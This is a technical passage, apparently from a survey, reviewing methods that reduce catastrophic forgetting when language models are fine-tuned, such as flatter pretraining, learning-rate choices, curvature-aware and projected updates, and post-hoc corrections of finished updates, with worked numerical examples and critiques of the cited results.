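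Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the most direct remedy, never lowering the learning rate. Their models, with 1 and 8 billion weights, did better after SFT when pre-trained at a constant rate than at a falling one, even though the falling rate could give better results before SFT. The constant rate also led to flatter minima.

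### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) lowers curvature more directly. Each training step has four parts.

1. Compute the gradient g on a batch of text.
2. Move the weights uphill by ρg/‖g‖, a move of fixed length ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Compute the gradient at this higher point.
4. Return to the original weights and take the training step with the second gradient.

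If ρ = 0.05 and the weights are on the floor of a valley, moving them 0.05 up the wall raises the loss by 0.125 where the curvature is 100 and by 0.00125 where it is 1. The floor is level, so a step using the ordinary gradient doesn't move the weights along it. A step using the gradient from partway up the wall also moves them toward the wider part of the valley.

With small batches, the uphill direction varies from batch to batch, and SAM should mainly lower the trace of the Hessian. With the full dataset, it should lower the largest eigenvalue. SAM cannot target the curvature along a later fine-tuning update, because the pretraining developer usually doesn't know its direction. It also computes two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

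### Flatter checkpoints in practice

Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on up to 192 billion tokens, using either SAM or AdamW. They fine-tuned each model on five datasets at many learning rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻², and compared the best combinations of new-task loss and pretraining loss that each model reached (its learning–forgetting frontier). For the 60-million-weight models pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on StarCoder, a code dataset, raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 after AdamW pretraining and by 0.1 after SAM, at the same fine-tuning loss. SAM's benefit was smallest on Tülu-3, a set of instructions and answers, perhaps because its text is more like the pretraining data.

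Models pretrained with SAM forgot less than AdamW models when Watts and colleagues compared models with the same pretraining loss. This suggests that SAM does more than slow pretraining, which would be much like stopping early. The learning rates also favoured AdamW, since the researchers tuned them for AdamW's pretraining loss and reused them for SAM.

Two changes that require less compute had a similar effect. Raising the peak pretraining learning rate improved the frontier up to 3 × 10⁻³, ten times the rate that gave the best base model. Shortening the final learning rate decay also helped. Decaying over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but decaying over only the last 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the best frontier after fine-tuning on code. Using SAM only during a decay over the last 10% of training kept much of its benefit and increased compute by about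 10%.

Watts and colleagues then tried this late use of SAM on OLMo-2-1B. They took a checkpoint pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and trained one copy with SAM and another with AdamW for 50 billion more tokens. The SAM copy then averaged 42.9 on ten general tests, and the AdamW copy averaged 43.2. They fine-tuned both copies on several datasets, chose settings that gave equal fine-tuning loss, and measured how far each average fell below 43.2. The SAM copy's drop was 31% smaller after fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics problems), 22% smaller on StackMathQA (mathematics questions from online forums), and 35% smaller on Tülu-3.

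According to the paper's conclusion, SAM brought no improvement on a fourth dataset, MusicPile, a set of text about music, although the results section describes SAM as more robust on all four. This exception is surprising because MusicPile was one of the datasets where SAM helped most in the small models. The two experiments also define forgetting differently, as a rise in pretraining loss for the small models and as a fall in test scores for OLMo-2-1B.

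A higher average score can come mostly from one test. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, lowered the AdamW copy's average to 38.9 and the SAM copy's to 40.6. About four-fifths of that 1.7-point gap comes from GSM8K, where the AdamW copy fell from 44.0% to 21.6% and the SAM copy from 42.5% to 35.2%. Someone who needs arithmetic from the 4-bit model would gain a great deal from the flatter SAM checkpoint, but on most of the other tests the two copies scored within about a point of each other.

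Watts and colleagues attribute the reduced forgetting to lower directional curvature rather than shorter fine-tuning updates. They fine-tuned the 60-million-weight models on code at one learning rate and measured the curvature along each finished update. This measure divides by the update's squared length, so shortening an update without changing its direction would leave the quadratic part of the measure unchanged. The curvature was consistently lower with SAM, and it also fell as the peak pretraining learning rate rose. This is good evidence that flatter directions contributed, but shorter updates may also have contributed, because the same learning rate can produce updates of different lengths. The measured curvature also depends on the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model, so it is not a property of the checkpoint alone.

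### Teaching an ability earlier

Developers can also make an ability more durable by including its training data in pretraining. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, taught them a subject such as music, and then fine-tuned them on another, such as chemistry. In some runs, they mixed part of the music data into pretraining.

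In the main experiment, models with 135 million weights trained on music in the second stage until they stopped improving. Their loss on music was then nearly the same whether or not they had seen music data during pretraining. After the third stage, which trained them on chemistry, the models that had seen more music data early on retained more of what they had learned. Testing their music ability before the third stage would not have revealed this difference.

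The models with early exposure had also seen more music data in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every model saw each music example once, either during pretraining or in the second stage. Moving examples into pretraining made the model worse at music before the chemistry training but better afterwards. The best way to divide a scarce dataset between the two stages therefore depends on whether anyone will fine-tune the model again.

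Their explanation uses a linear network in which some features matter only for music. Without early exposure to music, the network never learns these features, so later training on music must change features shared with other subjects. Chemistry training then overwrites those shared features. With early exposure, the network stores part of its musical ability in the music-only features, which the chemistry data never activates. That part survives because the chemistry update has no component in the directions that store it. This does not require the pretraining loss to become flatter.

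Real networks don't separate subjects so cleanly. This linear network is also strongly restricted, because a feature at exactly zero can never start to grow. The practical result still held for a model with a billion weights and for instruction following as the second-stage ability. Mixing a little general text into the second stage, or using dropout there, improved results further in the smaller model.

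### Learning rate, distance and path

For a fixed number of steps, a higher learning rate usually moves the weights further and so raises pretraining loss more. Many sets of weights can fit a small dataset equally well, and training with large steps may also end at a different set than training with small steps.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* compares learning rates at the same fine-tuning loss, which is more informative than comparing them after the same number of steps. It fine-tuned four models, each with about a billion weights, on Anthropic-HH and tracked their average score on six general tests. At any given training loss, the models trained at higher learning rates had lost more general ability, and their internal activations had drifted farther from the base model's.

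The paper attributes the difference to diminishing returns within each step. Doubling a step roughly doubles the drift but less than doubles the fall in loss. On a one-weight parabola with curvature 1, starting 1 unit from the minimum, a step of length 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.095, while a step of length 1 lowers it by 0.5. The long step therefore moves the weight nearly twice as far per unit of improvement. Short and long steps lead to the same minimum when there is only one weight, but with billions of weights the extra movement can leave the model at a different solution, farther from its old features.

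The paper's comparison does not show that the path matters apart from distance. The paper argues that models with the same training loss have moved equally far with respect to the new task, but their updates can still have different lengths in weight space. The comparison also relies on training loss, so it doesn't show which learning rate works best on new examples.

### Adjusting the rate to the loss

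Small learning rates can leave too much unlearned. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, propose taking small steps while the loss on the new data is high and larger ones as it falls. They start from a bound on how much a single step can raise the old loss:

rise in old loss from one step ≤ C₁η√ℓ + C₂η²ℓ

Here ℓ is the loss on the current batch of new text, and C₁ and C₂ are constants.

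The square root comes from the gap between the model's probabilities and the right ones. This gap is at most proportional to √ℓ, where ℓ is the loss, and it determines the gradient with respect to the output scores. If the inputs, the weights, and the slopes and curvatures of the activation functions stay within fixed limits, the gradient with respect to the weights is also at most proportional to √ℓ. The length of a plain gradient step is the size of this gradient times the learning rate η. A short step can change the log-probability of an old answer by at most a constant times the step's length, plus a smaller term proportional to the square of that length.

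The constants cover the worst direction and the worst old example, so the bound on the damage depends on the length of the step and is the same for sharp and flat directions.

To keep the main term constant, the schedule sets the learning rate to

η = η_base / √ℓ

with ℓ averaged over recent batches and η capped at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Below the cap, a loss of 4 gives half of η_base and a loss of 0.25 gives twice η_base. The bound on total forgetting still grows with the number of steps.

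Prashant and colleagues tested the schedule on chemistry questions, instructions in Galician and facts about the invented authors in TOFU. The table gives their TOFU results. The last column is the average change on four tests of common sense, general knowledge and instruction following.

| Model | Training | Accuracy on new facts | Change on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 53.5% | 0 |
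| Qwen3-4B | Standard SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B | SFT at a small fixed rate | 65.8% | −1.5 points |
| Qwen3-4B | Loss-adaptive rate | 83.3% | +0.1 points |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 52.8% | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Standard SFT | 83.3% | −9.0 points |
| Llama-3-8B | SFT at a small fixed rate | 69.5% | −1.4 points |
| Llama-3-8B | Loss-adaptive rate | 84.3% | −1.2 points |

Summed over both models and all three tasks, the average changes were a loss of 61.9 points with standard SFT and 3.9 points with the adaptive schedule, about 93% less. In these totals, gains on some tests can offset losses on others. On Qwen3-4B, the schedule also reduced the drop on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 13.9 points to 2.6, but the model's stated confidence was still less reliable than before fine-tuning.

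The results are impressive, but the comparison could have been more favourable to ordinary SFT. For each baseline, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the new task, but a slightly less accurate one might have forgotten much less.

The theory also fits the experiments only loosely. It assumes plain gradient steps, which shrink as the gradient shrinks, but the experiments used AdamW, whose step size depends much less on the gradient's size. With AdamW, the schedule may work mainly as a long warm-up that keeps steps short while the model still fits the new data poorly. Comparing it with an ordinary warm-up that has the same average learning rate would help settle this.

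### When forgetting is abrupt

*Learning-Forgetting Optimality in Supervised Finetuning* finds a gradual trade-off in some cases, where a developer can give up a little new-task performance for better retention. In other cases it finds a cliff, where some training recipes teach the new task without forgetting and others cause severe forgetting but teach the new task no better. Classical methods for protecting old abilities make little difference in these cases. *SIB*, a closely related paper, describes the cliff pattern as ordinary supervised fine-tuning that already avoids forgetting, which would leave such methods little to improve.

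The 2/η limit is one possible reason for such a sudden change, although neither paper's summary gives a cause. Suppose the fine-tuning loss has curvature 100 in its sharpest direction. At a learning rate of 0.019, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the displacement from the minimum along that direction by −0.9, and after 50 steps 0.5% of it remains. At 0.021, the factor is −1.1, and the displacement grows to about 117 times its starting size. A real loss is not a parabola and Adam has a different limit, but a small increase in the learning rate can still make a stable run unstable.

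Where the trade-off is gradual, both papers improve it by rescaling the weights in a way that flattens the loss without changing the model's outputs, so the benefit must come from the different updates the optimizer then makes.

### With only one checkpoint

Many developers publish only the final weights, after the learning rate has fallen, so users can't choose an earlier checkpoint but can still choose the learning rate for fine-tuning. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025) recommends a smaller learning rate for training on a specialized subject, and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* recommends the smallest one that does not reduce performance on the new task.

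To find a suitable learning rate, one can start low and raise the rate by a factor of two or three between runs, saving several checkpoints from each run. Each checkpoint needs to be tested on held-out examples of the new task and on old text or abilities. The best choice is the lowest rate that reaches the required result on the new task. Low rates need enough steps for a fair test, because a run that stops early will appear to preserve old abilities only because it has learned little. If forgetting jumps between two neighbouring rates while new-task performance stays the same, the lower rate is better, and a more elaborate method may be unnecessary.

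If the model still hasn't learned the task after a long run at a low learning rate, as can happen with new facts or an unfamiliar language, the loss-adaptive schedule is worth trying next, and it needs no old data for training. The pretraining optimizer is a sensible default for full fine-tuning because Liu and colleagues found it gave the best trade-off.

A user can also apply sharpness-aware training during fine-tuning. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) report in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning* that flattening the loss at this stage reduces forgetting and works alongside replay. However, this cannot change the curvature around the starting checkpoint. A solution that is flat for the new data may also be poor for the old data, so the user has to measure the loss on old text here too.

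## Steering or restricting the update

Whatever the checkpoint and learning rate, the new task's gradient determines the direction of the update. Most of the methods in this section change that direction, and nearly all of them approximately solve the same problem, which is to find the update that helps the new task most among all those that raise the old loss by a given amount.

### The best step for a fixed cost

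Let g now be the negative gradient of the new task's loss at the starting weights, the direction in which that loss falls fastest. A small update p lowers the new loss by about gᵀp. If the pretraining loss is at a minimum at those weights, p raises it by about ½pᵀHp. In *CGaLore*, Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2026) pose the problem for speech recognition as maximizing gᵀp while keeping ½pᵀHp below a fixed limit.

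To solve it, put a price ν on each unit of old loss and maximize

gᵀp − ν × ½pᵀHp

The slope of this expression with respect to p is g − νHp. Setting it to zero gives

p = H⁻¹g / ν

The limit on how much the old loss may increase affects only the length of the step, so the direction is always H⁻¹g. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ, the step is proportional to gᵢ/λᵢ, which is how strongly the new task pushes the weights in that direction, divided by the old loss's curvature there.

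Suppose g = (1, 1) and H has eigenvalues 100 and 0.01 along the two axes. The table compares three steps that each lower the new loss by 0.1 to first order.

| Step | Sharp axis | Flat axis | Length | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along g | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.125 |
| Along H⁻¹g | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00005 |
| Along H⁻¹g, with damping of 1 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.0001 |

The corrected step is about 40% longer than the plain one but raises the old task's loss 2,500 times less, because nearly all of its gain comes from the flat axis. The correction can't help if the new task's gradient lies entirely along a sharp direction. With g = (1, 0), g and H⁻¹g point in the same direction, so a gain of 0.1 raises the old task's loss by 0.5 with either step.

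Dividing by very small eigenvalues is risky. Suppose there is a third axis on which the new task's gradient is only 0.01 and the estimated curvature is 0.000001. For the same gain of 0.1, H⁻¹g now moves the weights 5 units along that axis, much farther than a quadratic estimate is likely to hold. If the true curvature there is 0.01, the step raises the old loss by 0.125, as much as the plain gradient step does. A small sample of old text easily produces such errors, because any direction that affects the loss only on text outside the sample looks flat.

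Damping adds a constant δ to every eigenvalue, so the step becomes (H + δI)⁻¹g. This is the exact solution when the objective also includes a penalty of ½δ‖p‖² on the length of the update p. With δ = 1, the step moves only 0.001 along the doubtful third axis. In the two-axis example, damping doubles the increase in loss on earlier tasks, but the increase is still more than a thousand times smaller than with the plain gradient.

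### A penalty on important weights

Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes during training to weights that were important for earlier tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in 2017 and used it to teach one network a series of Atari games.

1. Run the original model on old data and compute the gradient of the log-probability for each example. Average the squared gradient of each weight i to get its importance Fᵢ.
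2. Store a copy of the original weights.
3. Fine-tune on the new loss plus (ν/2)(F₁Δ₁² + F₂Δ₂² + …), where Δᵢ is the distance weight i has moved from its original value.

If the new task's gradient on weight i had a constant size gᵢ, the weight would stop at a distance gᵢ/(νFᵢ) from its old value. This is H⁻¹g with H replaced by an approximation of its diagonal. The method needs old data and two stored numbers per weight. It ignores interactions between weights, so its assumption most likely to fail is that the low-curvature directions of the old loss line up with single weights.

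Zhou and Xie tested elastic weight consolidation in their Qwen3-1.7B experiment on learning logical formulas while preserving translation. Translation perplexity rose to 4.77 with elastic weight consolidation and 4.75 with an equal penalty on every weight, no better than with no penalty. Scaling the penalty by each weight's importance therefore brought no benefit. Accuracy on the new task was 98.8%, almost the same as without a penalty, so the penalty may have been too weak to limit changes to the weights.

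### Reweighting the directions in a layer

The Kronecker-factored approximation makes H⁻¹g affordable one layer at a time. If M is the step that the new task's gradient would give the layer's matrix, and A and G are the approximation's input and output-gradient factors, the corrected step is

G⁻¹MA⁻¹

This shrinks the parts of M that respond to inputs common in the old data and the parts that change outputs the old loss is sensitive to.

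One method applies the correction once, to a finished update. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme tested it on a speech model with 367 million weights, trained on 151 languages, which they fine-tuned on Dutch recordings from the Netherlands and then from Belgium. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the word error rate on the Belgian recordings from 37.9% to 13.6% but raised it on German from 11.3% to 57.3%. With the correction, the German error rate rose only to 11.6%, but the Belgian rate fell only to 23.4%, losing about 40% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning.

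Their own method, CGaLore, uses the correction during training. At regular intervals it corrects the current gradient, finds the main singular directions of the result and restricts the optimizer to them until the next interval. This also saves memory, because the optimizer keeps running averages only for those directions. They report that it outperforms other methods for learning without forgetting in speech recognition.

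Kim and colleagues also take into account which inputs the new task uses. Their optimizer works in what they call a generalized eigenspace, which ranks input directions by their use in the new task per unit of risk to the old one. Both quantities come from activation covariances, C_old on text like that used in pretraining and C_new on the fine-tuning data. For a weight change that responds only to inputs along v, the ratio is

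vᵀC_new v / vᵀC_old v

The optimizer then works as follows.

1. Run the original model on both kinds of text and compute C_old and C_new for each layer.
2. Solve C_new v = γC_old v. Each solution is a direction v with its ratio γ.
3. Rewrite the layer's weights in coordinates based on these directions, scaled so that equal steps carry equal risk.
4. Take AdamW steps in the new coordinates, multiplying the step along each direction by γ/(γ + λ), or by a fixed minimum if that is larger. Here λ is a setting that controls how cautious the method is.
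5. Convert each step back to the original weights.

Suppose a layer has two input directions, with mean squares of 100 and 1 on old text and 200 and 50 on new text. The new task uses the first direction four times as much as the second, but the ratios of new to old mean squares are 2 and 50. With λ = 10, the method multiplies the steps by 0.17 and 0.83. The scaling in step 3 has already made a unit step along the first direction one-tenth as long in the original weights as a unit step along the second. If AdamW takes equal steps in the new coordinates, the weights move 50 times as far along the second direction as along the first.

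The change of coordinates already applies most of the H⁻¹g correction. A plain gradient step in the new coordinates, before any multiplication in step 4, becomes MC_old⁻¹ in the original weights, which is the layer formula without G. AdamW weakens this correction because it evens out step sizes, so the step in each direction is divided by the square root of that direction's risk instead of by the risk itself.

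Kim and colleagues combined the optimizer with LoRA and trained Llama 2 7B on MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics problems. The model's average on three tests of factual knowledge was 25.1 before fine-tuning, 17.7 after ordinary LoRA and 26.1 with their optimizer. Its average on two mathematics tests was 24.5 with ordinary LoRA and 26.3 with their optimizer. The rise above the original factual average came mostly from one test, where the score went from 5.9 to 12.0, while the score on TriviaQA fell from 52.5 to 49.2. On Qwen3-1.7B, the method added 1.6% to the training time and 15% to peak memory.

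The weakest assumption is that a direction is useful if the new text produces large inputs along it. Those inputs may be large because of grammar or formatting that the model already handles well. The ratio is also unreliable for directions that both kinds of text rarely use, because it divides one tiny number by another.

### Projecting away from the main directions of the weights

A hard projection blocks updates along some directions and leaves the rest unpenalized, so it doesn't require dividing by small eigenvalues. *Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) introduces subspace tuning, which chooses the directions using only the weights.

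1. Decompose each weight matrix W and collect its top k output singular vectors in U and its top k input singular vectors in V. By default, k is 99% of the number of singular values.
2. Let the optimizer compute its step ΔW from the full gradient.
3. Replace that step with (I − UUᵀ)ΔW(I − VVᵀ) and apply it.
4. Optionally, recompute U and V from the current weights every 10 or 100 steps.

The right factor removes the update's response to the protected inputs, and the left factor removes any change to the protected outputs. If U and V stay fixed, the top k singular vectors and their singular values do not change.

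Projecting the gradient before the optimizer uses it would not have the same effect. Suppose a model has two weights and only the direction (3, 1) is free. A projected gradient of (0.3, 0.1) points in that direction, but Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, and 20% of that step's squared length lies in the protected direction.

To measure this effect, Chavan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on eight short completions until it had learned them almost perfectly, then computed its loss on four unrelated sentences.

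| What the method projected | Share of the update in protected directions | Rise in loss on other text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 13.0 |
| The gradient | 69% | 0.72 |
| The gradient and the applied step | 0% | 3.28 |
| The applied step only | 0% | 0.13 |

The last two rows show that staying out of the protected directions is not enough. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. Projecting the gradient first makes it small, so the division enlarges the resulting step. Projecting the step only after the division leaves it short. The difference between 3.28 and 0.13 may therefore come mostly from how far the weights moved.

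The main experiment raises the same question. In a matrix with 4,096 inputs and outputs, protecting 99% of the directions on each side leaves a free block of 41 by 41, or 1,681 dimensions out of 16.8 million. A random step would keep only about 1% of its length after the projection. Chavan and colleagues also tried keeping the model close to the original with a penalty on KL divergence, which either failed to prevent forgetting or suppressed learning. But that penalty limits the change in predictions rather than the length of the update, so an ordinary run with an equally short update would be a better control.

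Chavan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for five passes over worked solutions to science questions. Standard SFT raised science accuracy from 60.2% to 76.1% but lowered the average on five general tests from 81.0 to 47.1. Subspace tuning raised science accuracy to 85.4% and lowered the general average only to 80.1.

The method needs no old data, but it rules out almost all possible updates, and sometimes too few remain. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could not learn a set of science questions until the researchers reduced the protected share to 90%. Recomputing the directions also loosens the restriction. On financial questions, doing so every ten steps raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 73.0% to 75.3%, but its general average fell from 1.3 points above the original model's to 5.3 points below it.

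Subspace tuning relies on the old loss being flat along the directions with the smallest singular values. But Staats and colleagues found that in Pythia, these directions can matter more than those with mid-range singular values.

### Projecting away from old activations

If some old text is available, one can restrict the update to preserve a layer's outputs on the inputs it receives from that text. The strictest version requires ΔWX = 0, where ΔW is the change to the layer's weights and the columns of X are those inputs. Each row of ΔW must then lie in the null space of Xᵀ, the set of directions perpendicular to every old input.

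Zheng, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Past, Future, All at Once*, argue that this condition is too strict to meet in practice. Sufficiently varied text uses every input direction at least slightly, so only ΔW = 0 satisfies the condition. They overstate the difficulty by assuming that each row of the update needs its own unused direction. Rows can share one, so a single unused direction allows a nonzero update. Still, a layer with 4,096 inputs may have no unused direction left after a few thousand tokens, so practical methods protect only the directions that the inputs use most.

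Fora, the method of Zhou and Xie, does this for one chosen ability.

1. Run 500 to 1,000 examples of the ability through the model, without answers, and compute each layer's activation covariance.
2. Collect its top 16 eigenvectors in Q.
3. Collect the top 100 output singular vectors of the layer's weights in U.
4. Train a full matrix M on the new task, adding (I − UUᵀ)M(I − QQᵀ) to the original weights.

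A small extra term, which never changed accuracy by more than 0.21 points, lets training adjust the remaining singular values of W individually. The projections are part of the formula for the weights, so the main part of the update produces no output for inputs along Q, however Adam changes M. However, because the gradient also passes through both projections before it reaches Adam, Fora is closer to the third row of the table above than to the fourth, although its experiments show no sign of damage from this.

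In the formula experiment, Fora prevented most of the rise in translation perplexity. Zhou and Xie also taught the translation model arithmetic. With Fora, translation perplexity stayed at 4.35, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 4.40. Accuracy on GSM8K was slightly higher with Fora, at 46.9% compared with 46.1%. When Zhou and Xie instead protected arithmetic while teaching translation, translation quality fell slightly, presumably because the two abilities share some of the protected inputs.

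In that reversed setting, protecting 4 directions worked about as well as protecting 64. This may be because Fora does not subtract the average input before computing the covariance. The top eigenvector may then mostly capture what all of a layer's inputs have in common, so protecting it would prevent a shift that affects every kind of text. Palit and colleagues traced much of the damage in their experiments to such a shared component.

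Fora protects an ability on the input side only if its sample of inputs represents that ability. Protecting several abilities together leaves less room for learning.

### Low rank and the choice of directions

LoRA limits how many directions an update can use, but not which ones. A rank-16 update to a matrix with 4,096 inputs responds to only 16 input directions, but these can be the ones along which the loss on earlier tasks curves most sharply. The rank does not limit the length of the update either.

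Low rank may create its own problem. According to Abro and Tahir's summary, Shuttleworth and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA adds "intruder" dimensions to a weight matrix, which are singular vectors nearly perpendicular to those of the original matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the singular values of these vectors and concluded that the vectors contribute to forgetting.

An intruder appears when training concentrates a large change in a few directions. Suppose the largest singular value of the original matrix is 5, and LoRA adds a rank-one matrix with singular value 10 in an unrelated direction. The top singular vector of the sum then points mostly in the new direction. With 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 with any one of the original singular vectors, though it can't be perpendicular to all of them because they span the whole space.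 Full fine-tuning can spread the same total change over thousands of small components, none of which becomes a top singular vector.

Variants of LoRA are designed to update the weights in better directions. MiLoRA initializes the two thin matrices from the smallest singular components of the original weights. It doesn't keep them there, so, as Kim and colleagues point out, the protection ends once training begins. After they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on mathematics data with MiLoRA, its average score on factual tests was 19.5, compared with 17.7 with ordinary LoRA and 25.1 before fine-tuning.

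OPLoRA keeps its restriction throughout training by placing fixed projections on both sides of the LoRA product:

ΔW = (I − UUᵀ)BA(I − VVᵀ)

OPLoRA applies the formula of subspace tuning to a low-rank update, but it usually protects only the top 16 to 128 singular directions. Its main risk is that the sharp directions lie outside that set. In Chavan and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-8B, OPLoRA with its usual settings retained more than SFT but still lost many general abilities. Raising the protected share to 99% recovered much of the loss, so the amount of protection may matter as much as the choice of the first few directions.

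PLATE chooses both sides of the update from the weights. Many rows of a weight matrix nearly duplicate one another. Cosentino takes the most redundant rows as the outputs to train, then uses the remaining rows to find the input directions in which the matrix has the least weight. The update is

ΔW = BAQᵀ

where B selects the outputs, Q contains the input directions, and training changes only A. With r outputs and k input directions, A has r × k numbers.

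Cosentino trained Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning examples written by DeepSeek-R1. PLATE and LoRA each raised mathematics scores by about 13 points. LoRA lowered the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by about 16 points, while PLATE barely lowered it.

Further experiments show that PLATE's choice of input directions, Q, affects forgetting more than its choice of outputs. In a small network that classified digits, PLATE lowered accuracy on the old digits by 0.20 points. With the same number of trained weights, replacing Q with random directions, or with those in which the matrix has the most weight, lowered it by 1.5 to 2.4 points. Choosing the outputs at random made no difference to forgetting and only slightly worsened learning. In Qwen2.5-3B, random input directions also changed predictions on old text two to three times as much as PLATE's own.

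This is evidence that weights alone contain some information about which inputs the old data uses. It is consistent with Zhou and Xie's results, because they protected only the top 100 singular directions, whereas PLATE confines the update to a small set of the least-used ones. But PLATE's theoretical support is thin, since it comes from an analysis of linear networks trained to classify, in which every row of a weight matrix lies in a space determined by the training data. The assumption most likely to fail is that old text rarely uses the directions that have little weight in a language model.

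### Deleting weights

Deletion Tuning fine-tunes a model only by setting some of its weights to zero, which restricts the update without estimating curvature (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*).

They apply this to the gate matrices, which control how much of each internal signal passes through a feed-forward layer. Each weight there gets a trainable score, which a smooth function turns into a multiplier between 0 and 1. The function gets steeper during training until weights with positive scores keep their original values and all others become zero. In the reinforcement learning runs, this zeroed fewer than 0.05% of the model's weights.

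After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 83.6% with Deletion Tuning and 83.2% with full fine-tuning. Deletion Tuning was weaker on small models, with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scoring 54.4%, compared with 60.5% for full fine-tuning. Across the three sizes of Llama that Lu and colleagues tested, Deletion Tuning kept the average score on six earlier abilities within one point of the original model's. The average fell by 1.3 to 3.1 points with full fine-tuning, and by up to 5.4 points with LoRA or with training on a random subset of the weights.

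One of those random subsets contained 0.05% of the weights, about as many as Deletion Tuning removes, so the small number of changed weights does not explain the difference. The limit on how far each weight can move may explain it. Deleting a weight sets it to zero, which moves it by exactly its original size, while ordinary training can keep moving it farther.

Curvature plays a small part at the start. The initial scores depend on each weight's size multiplied by the typical size of its input. The square of this product measures how much deleting that weight alone changes the layer's output, so training starts with the deletions that matter least. But Lu and colleagues measured the inputs on the new task's prompts, which are a poor guide to old abilities if those abilities involve different text. They also measured retention only after reinforcement learning, which often causes less forgetting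 than SFT, so the advantage may not carry over to SFT.

### Correcting a finished update

The simplest correction moves the weights part of the way back, from W + Δ to W + αΔ, with α between 0 and 1. This multiplies the quadratic estimate of the increase in the old loss by α². If the new loss is also a parabola along this line, with its minimum at the end of training, the model keeps 1 − (1 − α)² of the improvement. Going halfway back thus removes three-quarters of the damage and keeps three-quarters of the gain. The method needs no data and scales every direction of the update equally.

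SPACE, by Bao, Gu and colleagues (2026) in *Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, is more selective.

1. Decompose each original weight matrix W.
2. Collect its top input singular vectors in V until they account for half of the sum of the squared singular values.
3. Replace the finished matrix W + ΔW with W + ΔW(I − VVᵀ).

This restores the original response to the protected inputs and needs only the weights before and after fine-tuning. Like subspace tuning, it assumes that the main singular directions are the ones worth protecting.

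Bao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 100,000 mathematics examples and then applied the SPACE correction. The corrected model averaged 2.9 points higher than the uncorrected one on six mathematics tests and 2.3 points higher on six other tests. A trade-off between old and new losses would not explain gains on both. The uncorrected model had probably changed in ways that lowered its training loss without helping on new problems. In the larger Qwen3-14B-Base, mathematics training lowered the IFEval score from 65.4 to 48.8, and SPACE raised it only to 54.1.

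Abro and Tahir look at the singular values of the update instead of those of the original weights. They assume that useful learning produces a few large components and that the rest is random noise from training on small batches. Their method, DG-Hard, estimates the noise from the median singular value of the update and deletes every component whose singular value is below a threshold. For a square matrix, the threshold is about 2.86 times the median.

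DG-Hard is the edit that restored most of the medical Qwen model's arithmetic. Across all 14 of Abro and Tahir's fine-tuned models, it undid 81% of the damage on average where fine-tuning had lowered a score by at least three points. Where fine-tuning had raised a score by at least that much, it kept 73% of the gain. Moving the weights part of the way back to their values before fine-tuning undid 76% of the damage but kept only 56% of the gains, so DG-Hard's advantage is mainly that it keeps more of the gains.

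The noise explanation fits poorly with the curvature account. Sharp directions are rare in a large model, so a random move should do little harm relative to its length. If deleting the small components restores arithmetic, they must add up to a long move or include sharp directions. They could include sharp directions even if their singular values look random, because a singular value measures only a component's size, not its direction.

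Palit and colleagues succeeded by removing the largest component of the update, which DG-Hard would keep. The work on intruder dimensions also attributes forgetting to large components. The Palit and DG-Hard results come from different models and training data, so both can be right. A component's size does not show how sharply the old loss curves along it, so a rule based on size alone is likely to fail on some updates.

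Old examples make a more direct correction possible. Zheng and colleagues compute the gradient of the old loss on each of a small number of examples and stack these gradients as the rows of a matrix J. Their method, JANUS, then removes from the update every part that lies along one of them:

Δ − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹JΔ

They do this separately for each layer. The corrected update leaves the loss on each example unchanged to first order and reduces the empirical Fisher estimate of the damage on those examples to zero. Each example rules out only one of the millions of directions in a weight matrix, so much more of the new learning can be kept than under the condition ΔWX = 0, which prevents any change in the layer's output on the inputs X.

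The guarantee holds only near the weights where the gradients were computed, and only for the sampled examples. As the weights move, the gradients change direction, and the directions removed at the start may no longer be the right ones to remove. JANUS therefore starts from the original weights and moves toward the fine-tuned ones in several steps, recomputing the gradients each time and shortening a step if they change direction too much. Zheng and colleagues report near-perfect recovery of old knowledge with little loss on the new task. Correcting Llama 2 7B took 30 minutes on one GPU.

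Most of these corrections take minutes, so a user can try several on the same fine-tuned model. The user should choose among them by testing each on held-out examples of the new task and on old text that none of the corrections used.

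## Why a constrained update can still forget

Even when every fine-tuning step passes a check against old data, the model can lose the old ability, because the check covers only part of the change in loss on that data. In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) split that change into four parts and measured them in real training runs.

### Four parts of the change in old loss

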